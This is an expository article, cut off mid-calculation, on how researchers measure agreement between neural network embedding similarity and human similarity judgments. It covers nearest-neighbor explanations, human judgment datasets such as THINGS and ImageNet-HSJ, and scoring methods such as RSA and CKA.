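# Measuring agreement between learned embedding similarity and human similarity judgments

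## What does it mean for a network's similarity to agree with people's?

A neural network that works with images or texts turns each one into a list of numbers, its embedding. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space, and the closeness of two points is used as a measure of how similar the two items are. Image search, face recognition and document retrieval all rely on this measure. Researchers can also ask people how similar the same items are, and the network's human agreement is the degree to which its measure matches their judgments. Human agreement is one case of what *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) calls representational alignment, which is how closely the internal representations of any two information-processing systems match, whether the systems are brains or machines.

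Agreement matters in practice when a system justifies its decisions by resemblance. Suppose a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes, is trained to tell butterflies from moths. Given a new photo, it outputs "moth" and shows the nearest photo from its training data, also a moth, as the reason. This is a neighbor-based explanation, which justifies a decision by showing the training examples nearest to the case in an embedding space. But the person comparing the photos sees two insects that don't look much alike. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a similar case, in which the classifier is highly accurate. The mismatch doesn't mean the classifier has malfunctioned.

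### Distances and votes

An image classifier passes a picture through many layers of computation. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes the standard arrangement, in which all the layers but the last produce the embedding. The last layer computes a score for each class from the embedding and outputs the class with the highest score. The embeddings in the moth case have 512 numbers each, but two are enough to show how the measurement works.

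Suppose the new photo has the embedding $q = (3, 4)$, and two training photos have the embeddings $a = (6, 8)$ and $b = (4, 3)$. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings. To compute it, we subtract the matching numbers, square the differences, add them and take the square root.

$$d(q,a)=\sqrt{(3-6)^2+(4-8)^2}=5 \qquad d(q,b)=\sqrt{(3-4)^2+(4-3)^2}\approx 1.41$$

By this measure, $b$ is much nearer than $a$. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it depends only on their directions. To compute it, we multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide the sum by the product of the two embeddings' lengths (the lengths are 5 for $q$, 10 for $a$, and 5 for $b$).

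$$\cos(q,a)=\frac{3\cdot 6+4\cdot 8}{5\cdot 10}=1 \qquad \cos(q,b)=\frac{3\cdot 4+4\cdot 3}{5\cdot 5}=0.96$$

Now $a$ is nearer. It points in the same direction as $q$, so its cosine is 1, the highest possible value; a right angle gives 0 and opposite directions give −1. The same photo can therefore have different nearest neighbors in the same network, depending on the formula. The formulas agree on the nearest neighbor if the designer first scales every embedding to length 1, because then $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos$ and the smallest distance goes with the largest cosine. An old reason to prefer the cosine for text is that it ignores document length when the numbers are word counts (Cunningham and Delany, 2020, *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*).

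A k-nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new example using the labels of the *k* closest training examples. Suppose *k* is 3, and the three photos closest to a new photo are a moth at distance 1 and butterflies at distances 2 and 4. A simple majority vote labels the new photo a butterfly. A common alternative weights each vote by one divided by the distance. The moth then gets 1 vote and the butterflies get 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, so the new photo is labeled a moth.

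Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the nearest neighbor method to the *Book of Optics*, which Alhazen wrote in the early eleventh century. They attribute its lasting popularity partly to interpretability, since the method produces evidence along with its answer. They also note that somebody has to choose the space and the distance, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible.

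### Neighbors looked up afterwards

In most neural classifiers, the last layer produces the label, and a separate search finds the neighbors, which don't affect the label. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes the procedure, which goes back to a 1999 proposal by Rich Caruana and colleagues. It takes the new case's embedding from a hidden layer of the trained network, finds the training examples with the closest embeddings, and reports them next to the prediction. The search uses embeddings, even though raw pixels would be easier to search, because distances between raw inputs describe the data and reveal little about how the model works, as the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) points out. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) uses a typical set-up,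 with a 32-number embedding from the final hidden layer, Euclidean distance, and a display of the 50 nearest training examples.

Some designs use the neighbors in the decision. The hybrid classifier in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) compares a new input with its neighboring training points at each layer of the network and uses them to estimate how much the training data support a prediction. The examples it shows are therefore part of the calculation, unlike those shown with the moth classifier.

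To justify a label, Liu and colleagues search only among the training photos that carry the predicted label. In the moth example, the photo shown will therefore be a moth whatever the new insect is, so its label adds no evidence. Only its resemblance to the new insect can justify the prediction, and the person fails to see that resemblance. Liu and colleagues also consider a more neutral display, which omits the prediction, shows the nearest training photo from each class, and leaves the choice to the person.

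### Why an accurate network can pick an odd neighbor

When a network is trained to predict labels, it outputs a probability for every class for each training photo. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct class, and training adjusts the network to make the sum of these penalties small. Suppose one training photo shows a brown mottled moth that looks just like the one in the new photo, and another shows a pale green moth that does not. If the two training photos swapped embeddings, the sum would stay exactly the same, because both are labeled "moth". The green moth could then be the new photo's nearest neighbor, and training would not penalize the network for it.

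*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) puts the same point as an equation. The penalty for learning fine classes splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{coarse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{intra-class}}$$

The last term counts confusions between fine classes within one coarse class, such as two species of moth. Training a network only on the labels "butterfly" and "moth" leaves that term out. Training on species labels would include it, but those labels also wouldn't determine the order of photos within each species.

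If training goes on long enough, the effect can become extreme. Papyan and colleagues trained networks long after they had stopped making errors on the training data, using three network designs and seven image datasets. The embeddings of each class shrank toward a single point, the class average. The averages spread out until every pair was separated by the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(C−1) for C classes, or about −0.11 for ten. They named this neural collapse. It affects comparisons between classes as well as within them. In a fully collapsed network, "moth" would be exactly as far from "butterfly" as from "garbage truck", and hardly anyone would judge the three that way. Complete collapse takes prolonged training, but according to *MahaVar* (2026), the trend appears earlier, across many kinds of network and task.

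Some structure within a class can survive training on class labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of a standard image set, CIFAR-10, into five pairs and trained a network on the five coarse labels until convergence. The embeddings seemed to have collapsed, yet clustering them without labels could recover the original ten classes from the small differences that remained. The penalty does not reward this structure, so it presumably comes from the images and the way networks process them. Other training schemes preserve more of it. The network in *BioCLIP 2* (2025) learns to match pictures of organisms with the text of their taxonomic names, and after extensive training, variation within a species remains in directions at right angles to those that separate the species. Label training therefore allows the odd moth neighbor but does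 not make it inevitable. Even well-preserved structure may not match the order in which a person would rank the photos.

A network can also place two pictures close together because they share something a person would ignore, and this can happen without any labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a network that learned from a large collection of medical images without diagnostic labels. It placed chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients close together. By tracing the similarity back to the pixels, the researchers found that it came from text-like annotations on both images. In the general-purpose network CLIP, two photos of garbage trucks were similar partly because of a logo in the corner. A similarity score alone doesn't show which features produced it, so the X-ray grouping could be mistaken for medical insight.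 A classifier built on the X-ray embeddings reached 88.6 percent accuracy overall (averaged over the two classes), but on the part of the data that came from mixed sources, it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the cases without COVID-19.

### What the display leaves out

Anyone can inspect which examples voted in a nearest-neighbor classifier, what labels they had, and how much each one counted. When the features are few and named, a person can also see why two items count as near. Cunningham and Delany's introductory example has two features, a monthly salary and an amount, and their basic distance adds up the differences feature by feature, which can show that two applicants are close because their salaries are nearly equal. The same sum over an embedding has 512 terms, and nobody has a name for any of them, so the reason is harder to inspect. Even the total is of little use to users because,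 as *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability* concedes, distance in the learned space is neither meaningful nor familiar to them.

People have to guess why the network rated two images as similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. The viewer may think the network compared their color when it relied on their shape. A viewer who did see a likeness between the two moths could make the same mistake, crediting the wing pattern when the closeness came from a leaf in the background.

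Text has the same difficulty. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) observe that a high score between two documents may reflect shared meaning, a related topic, paraphrase, relevance to a query, or just the same words. One method they review splits a score into aspects the designer defines beforehand. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" score 0.76, with the shared concepts raising the score and the different number lowering it.

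In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) break image embeddings into about 1,500 recurring components, remove them one at a time and record how much the similarity of a pair of images changes. A linear formula using those changes could recover most of the variation in the similarity scores (an R² above 0.87, where 1 is perfect). Such methods are an advance, but they add a second analysis that itself needs interpreting, and an ordinary display of nearest neighbors doesn't include it.

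### Three questions about one moth

A person who objects to the moth's neighbor could be raising any of three issues, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

Human agreement means that the network's similarities match people's. To test it, researchers collect people's similarity judgments on a set of photos, compute the network's similarities for the same photos and compare the two. The test doesn't require the network to make a decision or give an explanation. The mismatch between the mottled moth and the green one is a failure of human agreement, even if every label is correct.

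*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that other researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The odd moth neighbor is implausible, but it comes from the embedding that the last layer used. If a designer replaced it with a look-alike from a second network, one built to imitate human similarity, the display would be more convincing but would describe a network that had no part in the decision. Liu and colleagues call this "persuasion rather than justification". An explanation can also be plausible when the label is wrong, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit. For example, a classifier that mistakes a butterfly for a moth can display a very convincing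 moth beside it.

Finding out whether the neighbors help people judge if a decision is right requires an experiment with people, on cases where the experimenter knows the answer. Liu and colleagues ran one on butterflies and moths. Success in such an experiment would not establish that the neighbors are faithful to how the network reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random content words whenever it is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlights are by design unrelated to how the classifier reached its output.

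## How are people's similarity judgments collected?

Researchers infer how similar two things seem to a person from the person's answers on a task, so the findings depend partly on the task. In some tasks, people give a degree of similarity, as a number or as a distance on a screen. In others, they only make a choice, such as which of two moths looks more like a third. In any of these tasks, people may find things alike for different reasons. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) gives the example of a beer bottle, which resembles cigarettes because both are age-restricted and a soda because both are drinks.

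### Ratings and arrangements

The most direct method is to ask people to rate how similar two images are. For *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks. Each person saw two photos and rated their similarity from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). The photos came in six sets of 120: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Both photos in a pair came from the same set, which gave 7,140 pairs per set. The researchers collected ten ratings of each pair, for a total of 428,400 ratings across the six sets, from more than 1,200 people. Averaging the ratings for each pair gives a table of similarities that can be compared directly with a network's table for the same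 photos.

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) points out two weaknesses of ratings. People may use the scale differently, so that one person's 7 is another's 5, and ratings assume that people can quantify the similarity they perceive. The reliability of ratings across people also varies by category. In Peterson and colleagues' data, it was 0.90 for animals but only 0.57 for fruits. Large sets of items also require too many ratings, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Collecting ten ratings for every pair of 1,854 objects would take about 17 million ratings.

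Arranging items on a screen is faster. The participant drags images until the distances between them reflect how similar they are. One arrangement of 118 images gives 6,903 distances. For a 2019 dataset, Cichy and colleagues had 20 people arrange 118 natural photos. In the same year, King and colleagues collected arrangements from 20 people for two sets of 144 photos, each with three photos of each of 48 kinds of object.

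The main distortion comes from the flat screen. Three photos can all be equally far apart, but a fourth can't be placed at that same distance from the other three, so a person who finds a dog, a chair, a banana and a truck all equally dissimilar has no way to show it. Researchers reduce the problem by repeating the task with different selections of items. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants repeatedly arranged different numbers of images inside a circular arena until their arrangements reached a preset level of consistency. The selection can also affect where people place the items. A person might put a moth and a butterfly side by side when the other images are trucks, but far apart when all the images are insects.

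### Choosing between items

In an odd-one-out triplet, the participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Picking C from A, B and C implies that A and B are more similar to each other than either is to C. Participants don't have to interpret a rating scale, but their answers don't show how much more similar one pair is than another, and a choice made instantly produces the same data as one made after a minute's hesitation.

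The third item in a triplet affects whether people pair the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) uses a tomato as an example. People might pair it with milk when the third item is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but not when the third item is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. If the other items are a lipstick and a rock, people could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Researchers can average out the third item's influence by showing each pair with many different third items. The similarity of A and B is then the share of those triplets in which people pair them.

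In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, people see a reference item and choose which of two other items is more similar to it. Each answer gives one comparison, whereas an odd-one-out answer on a triplet gives two, and random guesses are right half the time instead of a third. The experimenter controls what people compare, which makes the task convenient for studying small differences, such as those between two altered copies of one photo. But people must choose even if neither item resembles the reference, and the data don't show whether the two options were good or poor matches.

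Same-or-different tests measure just noticeable differences, the smallest changes that people can detect. The participant sees two images, usually an original and a slightly altered copy, and says whether they are the same. The method works only near the limit of perception. Everyone would answer "different" for photos of two different moths, however alike the moths looked, because the photos themselves plainly differ. Answers also depend on how long the images are shown and on which answer people favor when unsure. Researchers can measure that tendency by including some identical pairs.

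A participant can also compare two pairs of items and say which pair is more alike. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2007 method of this kind by Agarwal and colleagues, and a 2026 benchmark also uses the task. The pairs need not share an item, so the experimenter can ask whether two moths are more alike than two trucks. This makes the task the most flexible of the choices, but the question can be hard to answer when the moths match in color and the trucks match in shape.

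### Choosing two images out of eight

Roads and Love built the ImageNet-HSJ (human similarity judgments) dataset to cover all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. In each trial, participants saw a grid of nine photos and clicked the one most similar to the query photo in the center, then the second most similar. The median response time was 8.3 seconds. Each answer implies 13 comparisons, because the first choice was judged more similar to the query than seven other photos, and the second more similar than six. The 384,277 answers, from 5,572 people, therefore contain about five million comparisons, although the 13 from one trial are not independent of each other.

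To check that people were paying attention, the researchers included four catch trials in each 50-trial session, in which one of the eight photos was a mirror image of the query. Choosing it first scored 1, choosing it second scored 0.5, and missing it scored 0. They dropped sessions that averaged below 0.5 and weighted the answers in each remaining session by that session's score. Only people who averaged above 0.875 could do another session.

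There are more than 10³⁶ possible displays, and a random one is almost useless because people answer more or less arbitrarily when asked, for example, whether a banana, a squid or a tiara is most like a fire truck. Roads and Love therefore chose displays by fitting a provisional embedding to the answers they already had. They favored queries whose position was still uncertain and drew the other photos from the query's 500 nearest neighbors. As a result, many of the displays tested fine distinctions. But a photo placed among the wrong neighbors early on might stay there, so they also added displays with two photos from the query's neighborhood and six from outside it. If people didn't choose the two neighbors, their answers would help move the query elsewhere.

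The procedure produced stable similarities for a starting set of 1,000 images but not for the full set of 50,000. Similarities from two embeddings fitted to the same choices had a rank correlation of 0.81 for the starting set and 0.62 for the full set. For the full set, people's choices are therefore more reliable evidence than the distances fitted to them.

Converting data from one similarity task to another can add assumptions. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) turned the ImageNet-HSJ answers into odd-one-out triplets by combining the two photos a participant chose with one the participant had passed over. They acknowledge that this treats the two chosen photos as similar to each other, when the participant had only said that each was similar to the query. In one example, the query was a deer and the triplet was a dog,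 a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, with the canoe as the odd one out. Without seeing the deer, a person could just as well group the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles.

### The THINGS collection

The best-known odd-one-out data come from THINGS, a database of 26,107 photos of 1,854 object concepts. The concepts are American English nouns for things that can be photographed. For the similarity task, the researchers represented each concept with a single photo, without its name. The first full release, in 2020, had 1.46 million responses from 5,301 Mechanical Turk workers.

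*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the enlarged collection. Workers saw three photos side by side and clicked the odd one out. The instructions told them to focus on the object but gave no criterion for choosing the odd one. They earned $0.10 for 20 triplets and typically spent just under three seconds on each triplet. In all, 14,025 people made 5,517,400 choices, which would have cost about $27,600 at that rate.

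The researchers then removed about 15 percent of the choices by excluding workers who repeatedly answered too fast (for instance, with more than a quarter of their responses under 0.8 seconds), clicked in an overly repetitive pattern, or gave more than three different ages. This left 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 people, covering less than half of one percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. The triplets were random but balanced so that every pair of objects appeared together at least once, and about eight times on average.

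Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), who used the earlier release in *VICE*, caution that the data may reflect biases common among Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They add that a chef might group foods differently from other people.

### From choices to dimensions

Eight appearances are too few to estimate how similar two objects are, so researchers fit a model that pools information across all the triplets. Zheng and colleagues introduced the first such model for THINGS, SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding). It gives every object a list of numbers, much like a network's embedding, but it learns them entirely from people's choices, without processing any photos.

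The similarity of two objects, $S_{AB}$, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The model turns the three similarities in a triplet into the probability that people will put A and B together:

$$p(A,B \mid A,B,C)=\frac{e^{S_{AB}}}{e^{S_{AB}}+e^{S_{AC}}+e^{S_{BC}}}$$

Suppose there are two dimensions, "food" and "red". A tomato has the values (2, 1), milk has (1.5, 0) and a lipstick has (0, 2). The similarity is 3 for tomato and milk, 2 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The formula predicts that about 71 percent of people will pick the lipstick as the odd one out, 26 percent the milk, and the rest the tomato.

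In reality, nobody supplies the dimensions or the values. A computer starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{\text{choices}}\log p(\text{the pair people chose})\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{objects}}\sum_{\text{dimensions}}x, \qquad x\ge 0$$

The first part shrinks as the model gives higher probability to the choices people made. The second penalizes each value $x$ in proportion to its size, so a value stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough. The researchers set the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, by testing on choices they had held back. Because no value can be negative, a match on one dimension can't cancel a match on another. The penalty and the ban on negative values together make the dimensions sparse, meaning that most objects have a value near zero on most dimensions, which makes the dimensions easier to interpret.

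Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49 after discarding those that had shrunk to almost zero. A typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them. One dimension was high for animals, and others were high for metal, wooden or red things. These names are interpretations, which the researchers reached by comparing the objects that scored highest on each dimension with lists of properties that people had written for the same objects in an earlier study. With the enlarged collection, SPoSE produced 66 dimensions. Some of the new ones split an earlier dimension, for instance separating "green" from "plant-related", and others were narrower, such as "dessert" where there had been "food".

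VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) replaces the simple penalty with an assumption that each value is either close to zero or free to be large. It also estimates how uncertain each value is, and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects clearly have a positive value on it. On the earlier release, VICE averaged 44 dimensions and SPoSE averaged 52, and they predicted new choices about equally well (63.8 and 63.7 percent). When the researchers used only 5 percent of the choices, SPoSE did barely better than guessing, while VICE did much better. They also applied VICE to about 800,000 odd-one-out choices among 2,372 adjectives and found about 21 dimensions, including ones that seemed to reflect size and negative feeling.

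These counts depend partly on the method, so none of them should be read as the number of properties people use. On the enlarged THINGS collection, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, obtained 68 dimensions with VICE. A different method, in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026), predicted choices with 35 dimensions almost as well as SPoSE did with 66 (63.97 against 64.12 percent). The kinds of properties people use seem more stable than the count. Two raters in Mahner and colleagues' study judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as being food, and few to be purely visual, such as being round.

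SPoSE and VICE also fit values only for the photos in the triplets. They have no values for a new photo of a moth, so they can describe people's judgments but can't replace an image network.

### The noise ceiling

A model fitted to millions of choices may reach only 64 percent accuracy, mostly because people disagree with each other. Suppose 25 people judge the same triplet, and 15 pick the first item, 7 the second and 3 the third. The best single prediction is the first item, which matches only 60 percent of the answers.

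The noise ceiling is the average of this highest share over many triplets. For the 2020 release, the THINGS researchers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 random triplets and arrived at 67.22 percent, with a margin of about one point. Three estimates that Hebart and colleagues reported in 2023 lie between 67.67 and 68.91 percent. Guessing gives 33.3 percent, so a predictor's attainable range runs from about 33 to 67 percent. To show how much of that range a predictor covers, we rescale its accuracy:

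$$\text{share of attainable range}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{chance}}$$

For a network that matches 50 percent of the choices, the rescaled score is (50 − 33.3) / (67.22 − 33.3), or about 49 percent. Dividing its accuracy by the ceiling would give 74 percent, which overstates the agreement because guessing alone would score 50 percent. The 35-dimension model from 2026 reaches a rescaled score of 89 percent. The fitted models therefore predict people's choices about as well as the disagreement between people allows.

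The 67 percent ceiling applies to predictors that give everyone the same answer. Hebart and colleagues also showed some people the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 triplets apart, and estimated a ceiling of 86.34 percent from how consistently they chose. This is an upper bound, because people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, the gap between 67 and 86 percent suggests that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people rather than carelessness. A predictor that accounted for who was answering could in principle exceed 67 percent.

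The accuracy of a ceiling also depends on the number of responses used to estimate it. If three people choose completely at random, the most popular answer will get 63 percent of their votes on average, which would look like substantial agreement. With 25 people, the inflation is much smaller. ImageNet-HSJ has just one response to each display, so the ceiling can't be estimated directly. Born and colleagues instead pooled displays whose photos had the same class labels. This treats any two photos of a deer as interchangeable, so some of the disagreement they measured may come from differences between the photos.

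Even when people disagree about single triplets, combining their choices can give precise estimates of how similar two objects are. Zheng and colleagues collected choices for every possible triplet of 48 objects, each from a different category. Their model, fitted without any triplet that contained two of the 48, predicted only 59.2 percent of the individual choices. But when they combined the choices into one similarity for each pair of objects, the model's similarities correlated with people's at 0.90.

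### Which comparisons the datasets contain

A dataset can only test the kinds of comparison that its participants made. THINGS has one photo per concept, so participants never compared two photos of moths. Most of its random triplets combine very different things, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car. The larger collection still contains some information about closer comparisons. When Hebart and colleagues used it to predict similarity ratings within categories such as animals or vehicles, the predictions improved for seven of eight existing datasets.

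Researchers who want to measure fine-grained similarity usually have people compare items within a single category. In *MM-MDS*, Hout, Goldinger and Brady (2014) had people arrange photos by similarity within each of 240 object categories, which contained 16 or 17 photos each. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the odd-one-out task to materials alone. These datasets are closer to the odd moth neighbor problem, where every candidate is a moth.

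| Dataset | Task | Items and amount of data | Coarse or fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | Rating pairs from 0 to 10 | Six sets of 120 photos; 428,400 ratings | Within one broad kind in five sets; coarse in the mixed set |
| Cichy and colleagues | Arranging on a screen | 118 photos; 20 people | Coarse |
| King and colleagues | Arranging on a screen | Two sets of 144 photos; 20 people | Mostly coarse, with three photos of each kind |
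| Hout and colleagues | Arranging on a screen | 240 categories of 16–17 photos | Fine |
| THINGS, 2020 release | Odd-one-out triplets | 1,854 photos; 1.46 million choices | Coarse |
| THINGS, enlarged | Odd-one-out triplets | 1,854 photos; 4.7 million choices | Mostly coarse |
| *Core dimensions of human material perception* | Odd-one-out triplets | 600 photos of 200 materials; over 1.8 million choices | Within one domain |
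| ImageNet-HSJ | Choosing 2 of 8 | 50,000 photos; 384,277 answers | Both, with many fine comparisons |
| BAPPS | 2AFC with a reference; same-or-different | Small image patches and distorted copies | Fine |
| NIGHTS | 2AFC with a reference | Synthetic images that vary a shared theme | Fine |
| Levels | Odd-one-out triplets | Photos grouped by level of abstraction | Both |

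## How is agreement turned into a score, and what can the score hide?

Researchers use several formulas to reduce thousands of similarity judgments to one number. A network can score well on one formula and poorly on another, and even a nearly perfect score doesn't guarantee that the network's nearest neighbors will look right to people.

### Matching people's choices

The most direct score is odd-one-out accuracy, the share of triplets in which the network and a person choose the same item as the odd one out. To find the network's choice, Muttenthaler and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of all three pairs in a triplet. The network's odd one out is the item not in the pair with the highest similarity.

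Suppose the triplet is a cat, a dog and a candelabra, with cosines of 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.1 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra. Cat and dog are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the candelabra. The cosines can also go into the formula that SPoSE uses to predict people's choices, known as the softmax. It gives the probability of pairing the cat with the dog:

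$$p(\text{cat, dog})=\frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8}+e^{0.1}+e^{0.2}}\approx 0.49$$

Cosines range only from −1 to 1, which is why the probability seems low for such an easy triplet. Even the most lopsided triplet possible, with cosines of 1, −1 and −1, gives only 0.79. Dividing the similarities by a small constant, the temperature, makes the probabilities more extreme. With a temperature of 0.1, the pair from the easy triplet gets 0.997. The temperature doesn't change which pair ranks first, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

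Accuracy doesn't measure how clear the model's choice was. Cosines of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 get the same score as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2. Accuracy is also an average, and *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that averages can hide differences between models that do well on different items. For example, two networks could each match half of people's choices, one mostly on animals and the other mostly on tools.

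Measured agreement also depends on which layer is used. For networks trained on ImageNet labels, Muttenthaler and colleagues tested both the embedding and the last layer's class scores, and reported whichever did better. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the class scores consistently did better. A neighbor search normally uses the embedding, so the reported accuracy may have been measured in a different space from the one being searched.

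### Comparing two tables of similarities

For judgments that cover every pair of items, such as ratings and arrangements, researchers use representational similarity analysis (RSA). It correlates people's table of similarities with the network's, counting each pair once. Neuroscientists introduced it in 2008, and one of its first uses was to compare the responses of monkey and human brains to the same pictures. RSA suits such comparisons because it doesn't require matching individual neurons between brains.

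RSA often uses Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. Take four photos, which form six pairs, and rank the pairs from most similar (1) to least similar (6):

| Pair | People's rank | Network's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and dog | 1 | 2 |
| Wolf and fox | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and fox | 3 | 3 |
| Dog and chair | 4 | 4 |
| Fox and chair | 5 | 6 |
| Wolf and chair | 6 | 5 |

To compute the correlation, we take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each pair, square it and add up the results. Four pairs differ by 1, so the sum is 4, and with $n = 6$ pairs:

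$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\cdot 4}{6\cdot 35}\approx 0.886$$

Although the correlation is high, at 0.886, people and the network disagree on the most similar pair. If the wolf were a new case, people would expect the dog as its closest match, but the network would return the fox. The same six similarities give an odd-one-out accuracy of 75 percent. The four photos form four triplets, and people and the network both pick the chair as the odd one out in the three that contain it, so they differ only on the triplet of wolf, dog and fox.

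An RSA score also depends on how the researcher chooses to measure distance within each space and which correlation they use to compare the tables, as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance leave neither choice to the researcher.

In its most common form, CKA first shifts each set of embeddings so that its average is zero. For each space, it then makes a table of the dot products between every pair of items, including each item with itself. The score is the cosine between the two tables, treated as lists of numbers, and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one space places three photos at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and another places the same photos at −1, 1 and 0. Each table has a length of 2 and their dot product is 1, so CKA is 1/(2 · 2) = 0.25.

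Procrustes distance compares the points themselves. After the same shift, it rotates or reflects one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. Points on a line can only be flipped or left alone. Leaving them alone works better in this example, and the remaining distance is √(0² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, where 0 would be a perfect match. The method needs coordinates on both sides, so to use it with human judgments, researchers must first fit an embedding to people's answers, as SPoSE and VICE do.

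CKA scores from different papers may not be comparable, because there are different ways to estimate CKA's main component from a limited sample. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* lists three, including the usual one, which is biased, and warns that the choice can have a large effect on the score.

### Before or after a fitted map

Researchers can score a network's embeddings unchanged or first adjust them to fit people's similarity judgments. The usual adjustment is a linear map, which replaces each number in an embedding with a weighted sum of all its numbers. Researchers fit the weights to judgments of some images and compute the score on judgments of others.

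Suppose the first number in an embedding reflects the background of a photo and the second reflects the wing pattern. A new moth is at (5, 1), and two training moths are at (5, 2) and (1, 1). By Euclidean distance, the nearest is the one at (5, 2), which has the same background. A map that multiplies the first number by 0.1 moves the new moth to (0.5, 1) and the training moths to (0.5, 2) and (0.1, 1). The nearest is now the one at (0.1, 1), which has the same wing pattern. The map added no information to the embedding and only reduced how much the background counted in the distance.

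A score for the unadjusted space reflects the neighbors that a search in that space would return, while a score after fitting shows whether the information people use can be recovered by reweighting the embedding. The two scores can differ completely. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes a hypothetical system with 99 percent of its neurons devoted to signal A and 1 percent to signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. Because each system contains both signals, the two would look identical after fitting a map between them but very dissimilar under RSA. If a classifier displays neighbors from its original embedding, the score after fitting is weak evidence of how well those neighbors match human judgments.

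The two kinds of score are related but not interchangeable. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored many networks before and after applying maps fitted to THINGS choices. The rank correlation between the scores before and after was 0.77 on THINGS, and 0.75 and 0.52 on two datasets of on-screen arrangements.

Fitting also makes it harder to tell which network is more human-like. A full map for an embedding of 512 numbers has 262,144 adjustable weights, enough to compensate for large differences between networks. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured this problem by simulating experiments in which they knew the right answer. They took 20 image networks and fitted a map for each to 4.5 million THINGS choices. They then used one fitted network to generate answers in place of human participants, with as much random variation as real people show.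 Next, they fitted a new map from scratch for each of the 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers. If the procedure worked, that network would predict the answers best.

With 4.2 million training triplets, the comparison identified the network that had generated the answers less than 80 percent of the time, and with about 100,000 triplets, less than half the time. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time. The mistakes were systematic, as one version of CLIP often scored highest on answers that other networks had generated. Giving every network the same number of weights didn't help. Simpler maps made the right network easier to identify but lowered accuracy on the real human choices. Full maps had brought several networks close to the noise ceiling on those choices, with no clear winner. Real comparisons may be harder still, because the human mind, which produces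 the answers, is never among the candidates.

### High scores, poor neighbors

A neighbor-based explanation uses only a tiny part of the space, and overall scores give that part very little weight. Take 100 categories with 10 images each, and draw triplets at random from the 1,000 images. The share of triplets that lie within a single category is

$$\frac{100\cdot\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{1000}{3}}=\frac{12{,}000}{166{,}167{,}000}\approx 0.007\%$$

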